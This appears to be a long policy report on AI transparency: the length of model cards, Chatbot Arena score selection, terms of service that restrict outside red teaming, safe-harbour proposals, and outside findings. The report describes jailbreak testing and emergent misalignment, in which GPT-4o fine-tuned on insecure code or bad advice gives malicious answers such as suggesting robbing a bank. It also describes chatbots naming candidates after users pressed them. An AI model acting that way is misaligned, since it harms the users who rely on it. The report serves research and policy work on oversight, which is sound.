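The largest developers' cards are too long, the opposite of the problem with most of Hugging Face. For *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards and counted roughly 476,000 words, or about 33 hours of reading at 240 words a minute. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest on average. The three, who publish as Free Systems, tried to condense this material into trading cards. Their collection, *Model Cards*, now covers 28 models from nine developers.

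Campsie and colleagues found it hard to compare two models. Companies choose different tests, and when they do report the same one, they may use different versions, tools or amounts of reasoning. Older tests no longer separate the best models because nearly all of them score close to the maximum, and switching to harder tests prevents comparison with earlier models. Campsie and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good reason to invent its own test, because the existing ones miss a danger it cares about. But a buyer who wants to know which of two models invents fewer legal citations may find no comparable numbers in 60,000 words of documentation.

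A card's length also doesn't show that a company has been candid. A long card can include more admissions, but each one is easier to miss. For example, Claude Fable 5's card disclosed a restriction that was not visible in use, but readers had to find it in the passage on AI development.

A company can also mislead with accurate numbers if it chooses which ones to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper about Chatbot Arena. Visitors to that website vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, and companies like to quote the resulting ranking when they launch a model. The researchers found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4.

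A company that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the highest score can gain from chance alone. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and their measured scores scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. A reader who sees only that score cannot correct for the other 26.

LMArena, the company that runs the site, disputed much of the paper. It said that every developer could submit several versions, that it had published its policy on private testing, and that votes cast after release would correct a score that started too high by luck. It also argued that the researchers' simulation was unrealistic because the versions really differ, and that a developer that picks the one people prefer has picked a better model. That argument is good when the developer releases the version it tested. With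 Llama 4, Meta entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so it hadn't concealed the difference, but the ranking was a poor guide to the model people received. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its rules wasn't what it expected from developers, and it tightened the rules.

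### Late, thin and missing cards

Studying cards reveals little about models that don't have one. In the spring of 2025, Google delayed the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI didn't publish one for GPT-4.1. Google described its model as experimental and said it would publish a card when the model became generally available. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need a separate card. Both reasons have some merit, since a company that had to write 200 pages for every minor release would probably release less or write worse cards. But people were already using both models, and with very little effort each company could have published two pages listing what it had and hadn't tested, much like the cards that Mitchell and colleagues first proposed.

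xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card for it in August. Campsie and colleagues regard Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. Mamirov and colleagues had found enough material on Grok 4.1 to describe its coverage of refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, so the earlier cards were thin rather than empty.

The gaps are wider among image and video generators. The position paper *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) audits 14 popular ones. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. Of the rest, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to child safety and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The auditors point out that a company may have safeguards it doesn't document, but a school choosing an image generator would still have only the company's reputation to go on.

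### Disclosure in private

Cards mostly describe a model before the public has used it. Companies publish less about what happens afterwards, which can reveal weaknesses that no test anticipated. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies helped to found, examined whether 13 providers publish information about usage, research on effects on society, reports of incidents and policy violations, and user feedback. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) draws on more than 150 documents.

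The leading providers had made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on everything else. The rest of the field had made only limited progress on reporting incidents and violations. As a result, the public knows a good deal about what people use AI for but rather little about how often it harms them. For example, providers report the child sexual abuse material they detect, but the prevalence of other kinds of misuse is unknown.

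Partnership on AI is also concerned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly send information through private channels. Some private reporting is sensible, because a company that has just discovered a security flaw should be able to warn other companies without publishing instructions for attackers. Partnership on AI credits such reports with speeding up the detection of threats. Companies may also be more candid with a regulator than with a newspaper. But hospitals and outside researchers can't act on reports that only regulators have read.

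### Proposals for better reporting

There are many suggested formats, including two from 2025 cited in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard that starts with tests of chemical and biological dangers. It asks developers to explain what threat a test represents, how they built and graded it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability, how well people did on the same questions, and how the results led to the company's conclusion. With those details, a reader could judge whether a low score meant a safe model or a weak test. Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed "audit cards", which record who carried out an evaluation, what access they had and who reviewed the work.

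Chae and colleagues want cards for open models to name the other models used to develop them. Many developers train their models on text generated by other developers' models, and a model trained this way can pick up refusal behavior as well as knowledge. Without this information, a business that adopts the model can't tell where a fault came from or whether another company's model is likely to share it.

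Better formats would solve the problem of scattered information that can't be compared. They would do less to overcome companies' reluctance to publish bad results. One such format, STREAM, also calls for details of biological tests that the Frontier Model Forum would sometimes share only with trusted readers.

### A card with a failure rate in it

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier for detecting CSAM in images. Platforms already use databases of known abuse images, and a classifier helps them find images that aren't in those databases. The card has sections on training data, results for different groups of people, testing by partner organisations, suitable uses and known limitations.

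In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) highlight a racial disparity in the card's results. The classifier's main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. One of the article's five authors, Margaret Mitchell, also led the original model cards paper, in which she and her coauthors recommended reporting results by group in this way.

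A platform could use this number to decide whether to lower the score at which it sends an image to a human reviewer, accepting more false alarms to get fewer misses. The card's figures on precision (the share of flagged images that really are abuse) help it estimate how many extra images its reviewers would have to look at. The number also gives OpenAI a specific fault to fix, and outsiders can check whether the next version is better. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the test images may not be typical of what platforms see.

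A classifier is much easier to document than a chatbot because it does one job and makes two kinds of mistakes, while a large language model can fail at thousands of tasks in ways nobody has named. But the card does show how large a serious failure is and where it occurs, without explaining how to exploit it.

OpenAI took a risk in publishing the 61.3% figure, which could easily become a headline. Rodriguez and colleagues describe fear of criticism and legal liability as a major obstacle to openness in this field. They expect that other companies' classifiers have similar biases, but those companies don't publish cards, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's classifier is better or worse than theirs.

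## What terms of service allow researchers to test

Outside researchers who test a model to fill gaps in the company's documents must first accept the company's terms of service. The largest developers' terms mostly don't restrict ordinary testing, so a researcher can usually ask a model thousands of questions and publish how many it got wrong. They forbid bypassing a model's safeguards without permission, although outsiders test whether safeguards work by trying to bypass them. They also limit what people may build from a model's answers.

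### Which rules apply

Each company's rules are spread across several documents. Anthropic's API customers accept the *Commercial Terms of Service*, which incorporate the *Usage Policy* and several other documents. OpenAI's API customers accept a Services Agreement and must also follow the company's *Usage policies* (2026). Google has terms for the Gemini API, general terms for all its APIs, and a separate policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms that five companies had in force in November 2025 and found it hard to tell which of Google's documents applied to which product.

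The rules can also change during a study. Anthropic can revise its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, and OpenAI's current usage policies took effect on 20 November 2026. The table quotes the clauses that matter most to testers. OpenAI's clause on reverse engineering comes from the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, a later version took effect on 1 January 2026. The Gemini clauses come from Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* as they stood in April 2025.

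| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic (undated) | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safeguards | Bans "circumventing our safeguards" (November 2026) | Bans it "without prior authorization from Anthropic" | Bans any "attempt to bypass" its protections (April 2025) |
| Training other models | Bans it for "alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI models" (November 2026) | Bans using outputs to "train an AI model" without authorization | Bans developing "models that compete with the Services" (April 2025) |
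| Reverse engineering | Bans it, including "model extraction or stealing attacks" (May 2025) | Bans attempts to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services" | Bans attempts to "reverse engineer, extract or replicate any component" (April 2025) |
| Publishing results | Allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" (November 2026) | Sets no limit in its commercial terms | Bans disclosing "Generated Output" from some preview models (undated) |

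The other two companies in the comparison were xAI and DeepSeek. Davidson and colleagues found that all five companies prohibit "platform abuse", a category that often includes breaching a model's guardrails or getting round a ban.

Researchers can download many of Meta's models, so Meta has no account to suspend, but it can still set conditions. The licence for Llama 2, released in 2023, ended a user's right to the model if the user relied on its outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

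### Ordinary questions

Anthropic's terms seem to allow the 4,000-exchange test of medical advice in Welsh. Under the commercial terms, the customer owns the answers. The usage policy sets strict requirements for medical recommendations, such as review by a qualified person, but they apply to advice that someone might rely on, and nobody would rely on answers to a researcher's invented questions. Anthropic also gives an email address for reporting model outputs that people think are inaccurate, biased or harmful.

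OpenAI's policy is less clear. It allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" but bans "unsolicited safety testing", and it defines neither. A test of whether a model gives dangerous advice about medicines could fall under both. The ban may cover only the use of OpenAI's models to probe other people's software, because it appears in a list of prohibited uses of OpenAI's services, a few lines below breaking into other people's systems. The permission may also be narrow, because it comes at the end of a passage about training rival models and applies only "within these boundaries".

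OpenAI's *Usage policies* already contained the ban in October 2025, and no entry in the current policy's changelog mentions it. OpenAI probably wouldn't object to 4,000 polite questions about medicines, but a university lawyer couldn't tell the researcher that the policy clearly permits them.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, forbid users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output", so researchers can't avoid the API's charges by running a script on the consumer product. Typing in 4,000 questions by hand would take about 67 hours at a minute each. In practice, researchers therefore have to use the paid API for any large test, even when they want to study ChatGPT itself, which can behave differently from the API.

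### Testing the safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model does something its training or filters should prevent. Anthropic's clause bans jailbreaks and also "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". Read literally, that would ban one of the simplest safety tests, which is to ask a model directly for something harmful many times and count how often it refuses. Studies of models refusing harmless requests seem less likely to break the terms, because Anthropic states that running into a block isn't in itself a violation.

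Researchers can ask for permission. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program let approved applicants work with adjusted safeguards in those fields. The company's policy also exempts security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test, but this exemption is in the rules on attacking computer networks and doesn't obviously cover attacks on Claude itself. OpenAI may grant "specific partners" exceptions after considering who they are, what they plan to do and what precautions they will take. According to ConductAtlas, Google's general terms allow jailbreaking only in authorized safety and bug testing programmes.

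All three companies therefore allow some outsiders to test their safeguards, but each chooses its own testers. This may work well for a specialist firm that a company already knows, though it is less promising for a critic or for a doctoral student who has three months to test an idea.

### Building on a model's answers

OpenAI says it restricts training on its outputs for safety, because a model trained on them can acquire its models' capabilities without the safeguards. It also has an obvious commercial reason to stop rivals from distilling its models.

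The May 2025 agreement forbade customers to use output to develop competing models. The policy wording that took effect in November 2026 restricts evaluation more. It prohibits people from supplying rubrics, labels, scores or rankings, among other things, for training a substitute, "even if you do not train the resulting model". It also covers evaluation outputs that someone later uses for training.

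Suppose the researcher runs the Welsh test five times and publishes all 20,000 answers, with a mark for each, so that others can check the marking. Another company could download the file and train a chatbot on it. It isn't clear whether the researcher would then have "supplied" training material. A cautious researcher might publish only the final scores, which nobody could then check. The Foundation Model Transparency Index criticised companies for publishing test results that outsiders can't reproduce, and this clause could lead independent researchers to do the same.

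Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to train "competing AI models", but its usage policy requires authorization before anyone trains any AI model on Claude's outputs. Chae and colleagues thought that a model trained on another model's text could pick up that model's refusal behaviour. A researcher testing this might train a very small model on Claude's answers. The small model would hardly compete with Claude, but the researcher would still need Anthropic's permission.

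In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI made an exception for models that classify or organise data, provided the customer didn't distribute them. A researcher could use the exception to build a detector of false statements, for example, but it would no longer apply if they released the detector alongside a paper.

The bans on reverse engineering affect fewer people. They still allow ordinary black-box testing and mainly restrict attempts to work out how a company built its model, such as estimating the model's size from its answers. OpenAI now also forbids getting around its safeguards to extract "protected reasoning", which affects studies of whether the reasoning summaries it sells match the reasoning it hides.

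### Publishing what the tests found

Some database companies have long forbidden customers to publish benchmark results without permission. Anthropic's commercial terms don't contain such a clause, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement didn't either. OpenAI's agreement did forbid customers to put the company's name on their websites without written permission. Taken literally, this would cover a table of test results, but the clause is headed "No Publicity" and seems to be about marketing.

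Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* come closest to a real limit. They let customers use preview models only "for evaluation and testing purposes" and forbid them to disclose the output to a third party. A researcher testing such a model couldn't show its Welsh answers to a pharmacist at another institution or print examples in a paper. The researcher might be allowed to publish a score, since a score isn't output. A company has a fair reason for such a rule, because a preview may have faults that are gone by the final release.

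On its enterprise platform, Google also exempts many models from the rule, including Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as well as paid preview products in general. The rule is therefore less likely to apply to a tester who pays for the model.

### Studies of people

Davidson and colleagues found several clauses that could hinder tests of how models treat people or how people respond to them. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restrict using their models to impersonate humans, which affects psychology experiments that compare a model with a person without telling participants which is which. Anthropic forbids most systems for inferring people's emotions. OpenAI forbids classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, although social scientists have studied links between online behaviour and personality for years. OpenAI also requires prior approval for national security uses,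 but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting it.

Some of these clauses may be less restrictive than Davidson and colleagues fear. OpenAI bans inferring emotions only in workplaces and education, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. Its ban on predicting crime applies to predictions based "solely" on personal traits or on profiling, which may leave room for work on what people have written. A court or a company might read the wording either way. Davidson and colleagues' comparison shows where the language is unclear, but they acknowledge that they would need to interview affected researchers to confirm how it affects research.

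One proposal is a standard "Research Use" addendum to companies' terms that would expressly permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, under ethical oversight. Universities already license proprietary software and datasets in much the same way. The oversight might need some thought, because university ethics committees mostly exist to protect study participants and may have little experience of judging whether a study of jailbreaks could help attackers.

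### The safe harbour proposal

In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues published the best-known proposal for protecting testers, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) They asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test models in good faith and follow published rules. Hundreds of people signed an open letter making the same request.

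Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when enforcing their policies, and the researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Several companies ran bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, and some had safe harbours for security researchers. Most of these covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to an account, and didn't protect someone who got a model to produce hate speech in order to show that it would. Meta and Anthropic also kept "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so researchers couldn't know in advance whether the safe harbour would protect them.

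The proposal has two parts, a legal safe harbour and a technical one. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to bring claims under American laws on computer access and copyright, and waives any terms that would forbid the research. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that the research was in good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offers an appeal, and reinstates accounts it suspended by mistake. It also promises not to limit research for fear that the results might be bad for business.

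In return for a legal safe harbour, researchers must report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy, avoid damaging systems, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Protection depends on what they did rather than who they are, and they may have to justify their actions afterwards in court, so a criminal who merely claims to be a researcher gains nothing. A safe harbour also does not protect anyone from prosecution, which matters for tests of image generators because some images are illegal to produce for any reason.

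After reading an early draft of the paper by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. OpenAI's November 2026 usage policies ban unsolicited safety testing and circumventing safeguards, and they don't mention a safe harbour. A researcher who wanted to rely on the 2024 promise would have to work out which document takes precedence.

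In late 2026, the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mainly protect researchers who have permission in advance. None of the clauses in the table gives other researchers a right to bypass safeguards in good faith. This falls short of the safe harbour Longpre and colleagues asked for, which is most useful to researchers the company didn't choose.

### Reporting a flaw to everyone who has it

A researcher who finds a flaw also has to decide whom to tell. Many flaws affect several companies' models at once, as the blackmail test showed, so a report to one developer doesn't protect the others' customers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Longpre and a larger group published in 2025, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and rules of engagement for the people who look for them. It recommends that developers run disclosure programmes that cover more than security and legally protect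 those who report. It also proposes a shared centre that would pass each report to every company whose model might be affected.

The idea comes from software security, where researchers commonly tell the maker about a flaw privately and publish after a deadline. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can often repair faulty code and show that the fault is gone, while a model trained to resist one jailbreak may still give in to a slightly different wording. The deadline would then pass with the problem only partly solved. Even so, a deadline gives the company a reason to act, and with a standard report everyone would at least know which model the researcher tested and how to repeat the result.

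### Suspended accounts

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't count the cases or judge whether the companies had good reasons.

The paper openly describes one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors. Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus showed that Midjourney's image generator could produce close copies of existing pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for the work, without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, and the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. Opening a new account was difficult because Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses. According to the paper, Midjourney added penalties for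 this sort of research to its terms.

Losing access to an account can do more damage than losing the credit in it, because researchers often use the same account for all their other work. Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer has broken its rules. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem, but accepts no liability for lost data. If it suspended the Welsh researcher after three of the five passes, the researcher would have spent $528 on an unfinished study.

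A dispute with Anthropic starts with 45 days of informal talks and can then go to arbitration, in Dublin for most European customers and in San Francisco for nearly everyone else. Few people would go through that process over $528. Appealing to the company is more practical, and OpenAI offers appeals to users who think it has made a mistake. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also require the company to act "reasonably and objectively" before it suspends anyone. But those terms cover consumer products such as ChatGPT, and API customers in Europe have a separate business contract.

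Both Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement generally limit a customer's liability for damages under the contract to what the customer paid in the previous year, which for this researcher would be $880. OpenAI's limit doesn't apply to "willful misconduct", and OpenAI might describe a deliberate jailbreak that way. Neither limit applies to the customer's duty to pay certain claims by third parties, including claims that arise from breaking the usage rules.

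### What researchers need and what they fear

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager interviewed AI researchers in 2023 about what kinds of access they most needed. They found that insufficient access often limited research, but that needs varied greatly between fields. They recommended "research APIs" that would give each approved study only the access it needs. These would help researchers who need, say, token probabilities, but would do little for those who need only an ordinary account and a promise that the company won't close it.

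Longpre et al. draw their evidence from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and it mainly concerns researchers' fear of losing their accounts. They report that some researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tries something, while others choose tamer attacks than the ones they think matter. Some share their findings only with close contacts because they don't know what they may publish. People in the discussions also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved a researcher's chances of getting into its access programmes.

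These accounts make it believable that the terms deter some research, but they can't show how much. Longpre and colleagues note that their sample leaves out everyone who decided not to do safety research, including anyone the terms frightened away, which could make deterrence look rarer than it is. However, they were also campaigning for a policy change, and people with a bad experience are more likely to join a campaign, which could make deterrence look more common than it is.

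Researchers' choice of models only partly supports the deterrence argument. Longpre and colleagues found that most of this kind of research concentrated on Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's models. Llama's popularity fits the argument, since no one can suspend access to a downloaded copy. The popularity of OpenAI's models fits less well, because the company's terms forbade much of the work, though Longpre and colleagues add that enforcement was often lax. A better test would follow researchers from the start, including those who hadn't yet chosen a topic, and record which projects they dropped and why.

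### The copyright ruling of October 2024

Researchers also have legal worries beyond a company's contract. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorization. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them against people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, and some lawyers feared that a model's safeguards might count as such a lock. These fears had some basis, because when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

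Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201. A petition filed in 2023 asked for one that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. In October 2024, the Librarian refused the exemption on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. The Register accepted that the research was important but concluded that the obstacles came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, including their power to close accounts, so an exemption from copyright law wouldn't remove them.

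The petitioners lost, but the decision did not find that red teaming breaks copyright law. It also supported much of the case for safe harbours, since a company could remove the obstacles she described by changing its own terms. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

### Telling a researcher from an attacker

Companies reply that they often can't tell good-faith testing from misuse. Suppose 1,000 accounts try to bypass a model's filters for dangerous biology in one month, and 50 belong to researchers. If the company suspends all 1,000, one suspension in 20 is a mistake. If it spares everyone who claims to be a researcher, the other 950 will soon learn to claim the same. An appeals process sorts people more accurately, but if all the researchers and half the others appeal, staff have to read 525 appeals to find 50 researchers.

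Companies also have difficulty telling copying from evaluation. A rival trying to distil a model and a careful evaluator both send it a large and varied set of questions and store the answers. The company may not learn that a user was copying its model until a suspiciously similar one appears.

This reply is much stronger against a technical safe harbour than against a legal one. A filter has to block or allow a request within seconds, but a company has months to decide whether to sue and can look at what the person did with the results. It could therefore promise not to sue good-faith researchers without weakening its filters. This promise would not solve the account problem, but the company would give up very little by making it.

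For account access, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profits decide which researchers to trust. Each organisation would have API keys traceable to it and would answer for any misuse. Meta had already tried a similar arrangement for social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. The 50 researchers in the example would then be known in advance, and the company could treat the other 950 accounts as strictly as it liked. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company might accept only a few partners or leave out the most critical ones. An artist like Southen might also struggle to find a university willing to take responsibility for the work.

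## Weaknesses that outsiders found through paid access

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which any paying customer could use, to train GPT-4o to write insecure code. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called "emergent misalignment".

### Six thousand bad answers

Fine-tuning is extra training for a finished model. The customer uploads a file of sample conversations, each with a request and the answer the model should give. The AI company then adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. The customer can use this private version of the model through the API, but the company keeps the weights. Businesses use fine-tuning for routine purposes such as teaching a model their house style.

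According to Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Betley's training file held 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with vulnerable code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), another follow-up, notes that the effect didn't appear in control experiments where the training code was secure, or where it was insecure but the conversation presented it as educational. Insecure code alone therefore can't explain the change, and it seems to matter whether the user asked for that code.

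Wang and most of the other researchers on that follow-up worked at OpenAI, so their paper is also the company's most substantial response. They wrote bad advice in eight more fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. Every set made the model broadly misaligned. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on bad car advice. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model listed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money first.

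Training models on subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than training them on obviously wrong advice. That would be worrying for a business that is careless with its training data, because its staff would miss subtle errors. But the grading may explain part of the difference, since models trained on absurd advice gave absurd answers more often, and the graders counted those as incoherent rather than malicious.

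The OpenAI team then examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into simpler patterns, about 2.1 million in this case. One pattern, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, grew much stronger after the bad training. When the researchers added it to the ordinary GPT-4o, the model became malicious, and when they subtracted it from the misaligned versions, those versions became less malicious. Training the insecure-code model on another 120 examples, all of secure code, was enough to bring its misalignment score down to 0%.

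It is less clear how often this happens by accident. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on data written by people instead of by a model, they got broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Betley's group found the effect through a customer account, but finding the cause would have required access to GPT-4o's internal activity, which OpenAI doesn't sell. Outsiders who want to study a model's internal activity have to use models they can download. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. By strengthening a single pattern of internal activity, they made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that matched the harmful patterns and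 found recurring stories about villains and domination.

OpenAI's researchers credit Betley and colleagues with discovering emergent misalignment, so the company probably didn't know about this weakness when it wrote GPT-4o's system card. That makes the case a poor example of a developer withholding a known weakness.

### A test that depends on what is for sale

Outsiders can run the same experiment on a closed model only if its developer sells fine-tuning. Anthropic doesn't offer fine-tuning through its own API, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* Some customers can fine-tune Claude models in a preview on Amazon's Bedrock service. Anthropic's access programme gives approved safety researchers free credit for the standard models only, so it doesn't let them fine-tune.

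A company has a legitimate reason not to sell fine-tuning, since Betley's experiment shows that a customer with 6,000 examples can turn a fairly safe model into a malicious one. Withholding the service prevents customers from doing this. The company might also argue that its customers don't need a warning about a risk they can't encounter.

The effect doesn't depend on customers, which makes the second argument weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues also produced it in o3-mini, a reasoning model, through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They deliberately used a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Developers use reinforcement learning to build their own models, and a faulty grader could produce the same effect by accident, which only the developer could check for.

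GPT-4o became the standard example of emergent misalignment partly because OpenAI sold outsiders access to fine-tune it. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4o was more susceptible than closed rivals that outsiders couldn't fine-tune.

### Wrong deadlines for voters

Most outside tests need only a list of questions and someone who knows the answers. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) hired a consultancy, Dewey Square Group, to ask seven chatbots voters' questions. NPR reported the results the day before the vote. In October, 13.9% of answers about the logistics of voting were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's story. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, skip a required step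 or turn up on the wrong day.

Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the overall average implies that the other four averaged about 7%. Claude's mistakes included registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, which is worse than giving dates that are too early.

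The choice of questions also affects the headline number. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the news coverage, puts IFPG's October error rate at 5.1% across all voter questions. In May, The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) had reported a 90% failure rate on election questions in a study by Forum AI, which also counted bias and poor choice of sources as failures.

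Microsoft replied that it had improved Copilot's answers. Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG answered that it had separately compared Claude's API and web responses and found them similar. Bot Mutiny describes this comparison as internal, so readers have to take IFPG's unpublished check on trust.

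NPR also tested whether five chatbots would say whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but four produced lists of candidates after reporters said they were in a hurry. OpenAI said the test didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that in one week in September, about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude included a request for advice on how to vote. Paid API access doesn't give outsiders that kind of figure. The figure makes the failure look rarer, but rarity doesn't excuse a failure if the company has promised that its chatbot won't endorse candidates.

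### Why the chatbot and the API can disagree

A company builds a chatbot by adding standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, tools such as web search, and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations to a model. An API customer gets the model and has to supply most of the rest. For questions about voting, web search may matter most, because without it the model relies on training data that may predate this year's deadlines.

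Anthropic's objection therefore has a factual basis. The company told NPR that it had recently changed Claude's standing instructions on its website to improve answers to requests for voting advice, and such a change wouldn't affect the answers researchers get through the API.

Companies have objected to testing through an API before. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) tested several models on election questions. Raters judged 51% of the answers inaccurate, VOA reported, and Meta complained that the researchers had used an API instead of its public Meta AI product.

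de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, raise the problem themselves. They tested six models in June 2026 on questions about ten states, in English and Spanish. They turned on web search and located each query in the right state, but they reached five of the models through APIs, and they warn that these may lack the election safeguards in the consumer products. Meta offered no comparable API for the sixth, so analysts typed in all 400 questions by hand.

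They judged 29% of the English answers to ordinary voter questions incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered 150 of these questions once, so the margin of error on Sonnet's figure is about eight points. That is too wide to separate Sonnet from Grok, DeepSeek or Meta's model, which all scored between 61% and 66%, but the 25-point gap to GPT-5.5 is far larger than the margin of error.

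Every model did worse in Spanish. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55% overall, and from 64% to 50% for Sonnet. The Welsh medicines researcher had suspected this kind of gap.

The best evidence on how far APIs and chatbots diverge comes from a study of pseudoscience. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked the same models, through the API and on the web, to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist argument about genes and migration from 0 to 100. The table shows some of their average scores from February 2026.

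| Model | API | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 48.8 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

Grok was more sceptical on the web than through the API, while Gemini was less sceptical on the web, so a tester can't assume that the API makes a model look worse. Grok's low web score looks more like a malfunction than a considered judgement, since 13 of its 15 answers were a bare zero and the other two were around 40. Three months earlier, the same model had scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the web.

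Claude Opus 4.1 showed the clearest difference in safeguards. On the web, it refused to rate the statement in all 15 attempts, on the grounds that a number would lend credibility to a loaded claim. Through the API, it rated the statement 25 every time, so a tester using only the API would have reported no refusals.

Scarso and colleagues set the API to give the least random answers. They couldn't do this on the web, so some of the smaller gaps may come from that setting. They also stopped using OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, after its scores differed from those from the companies' own APIs by up to ten points. de la Fuente and colleagues used OpenRouter for all five of their API models.

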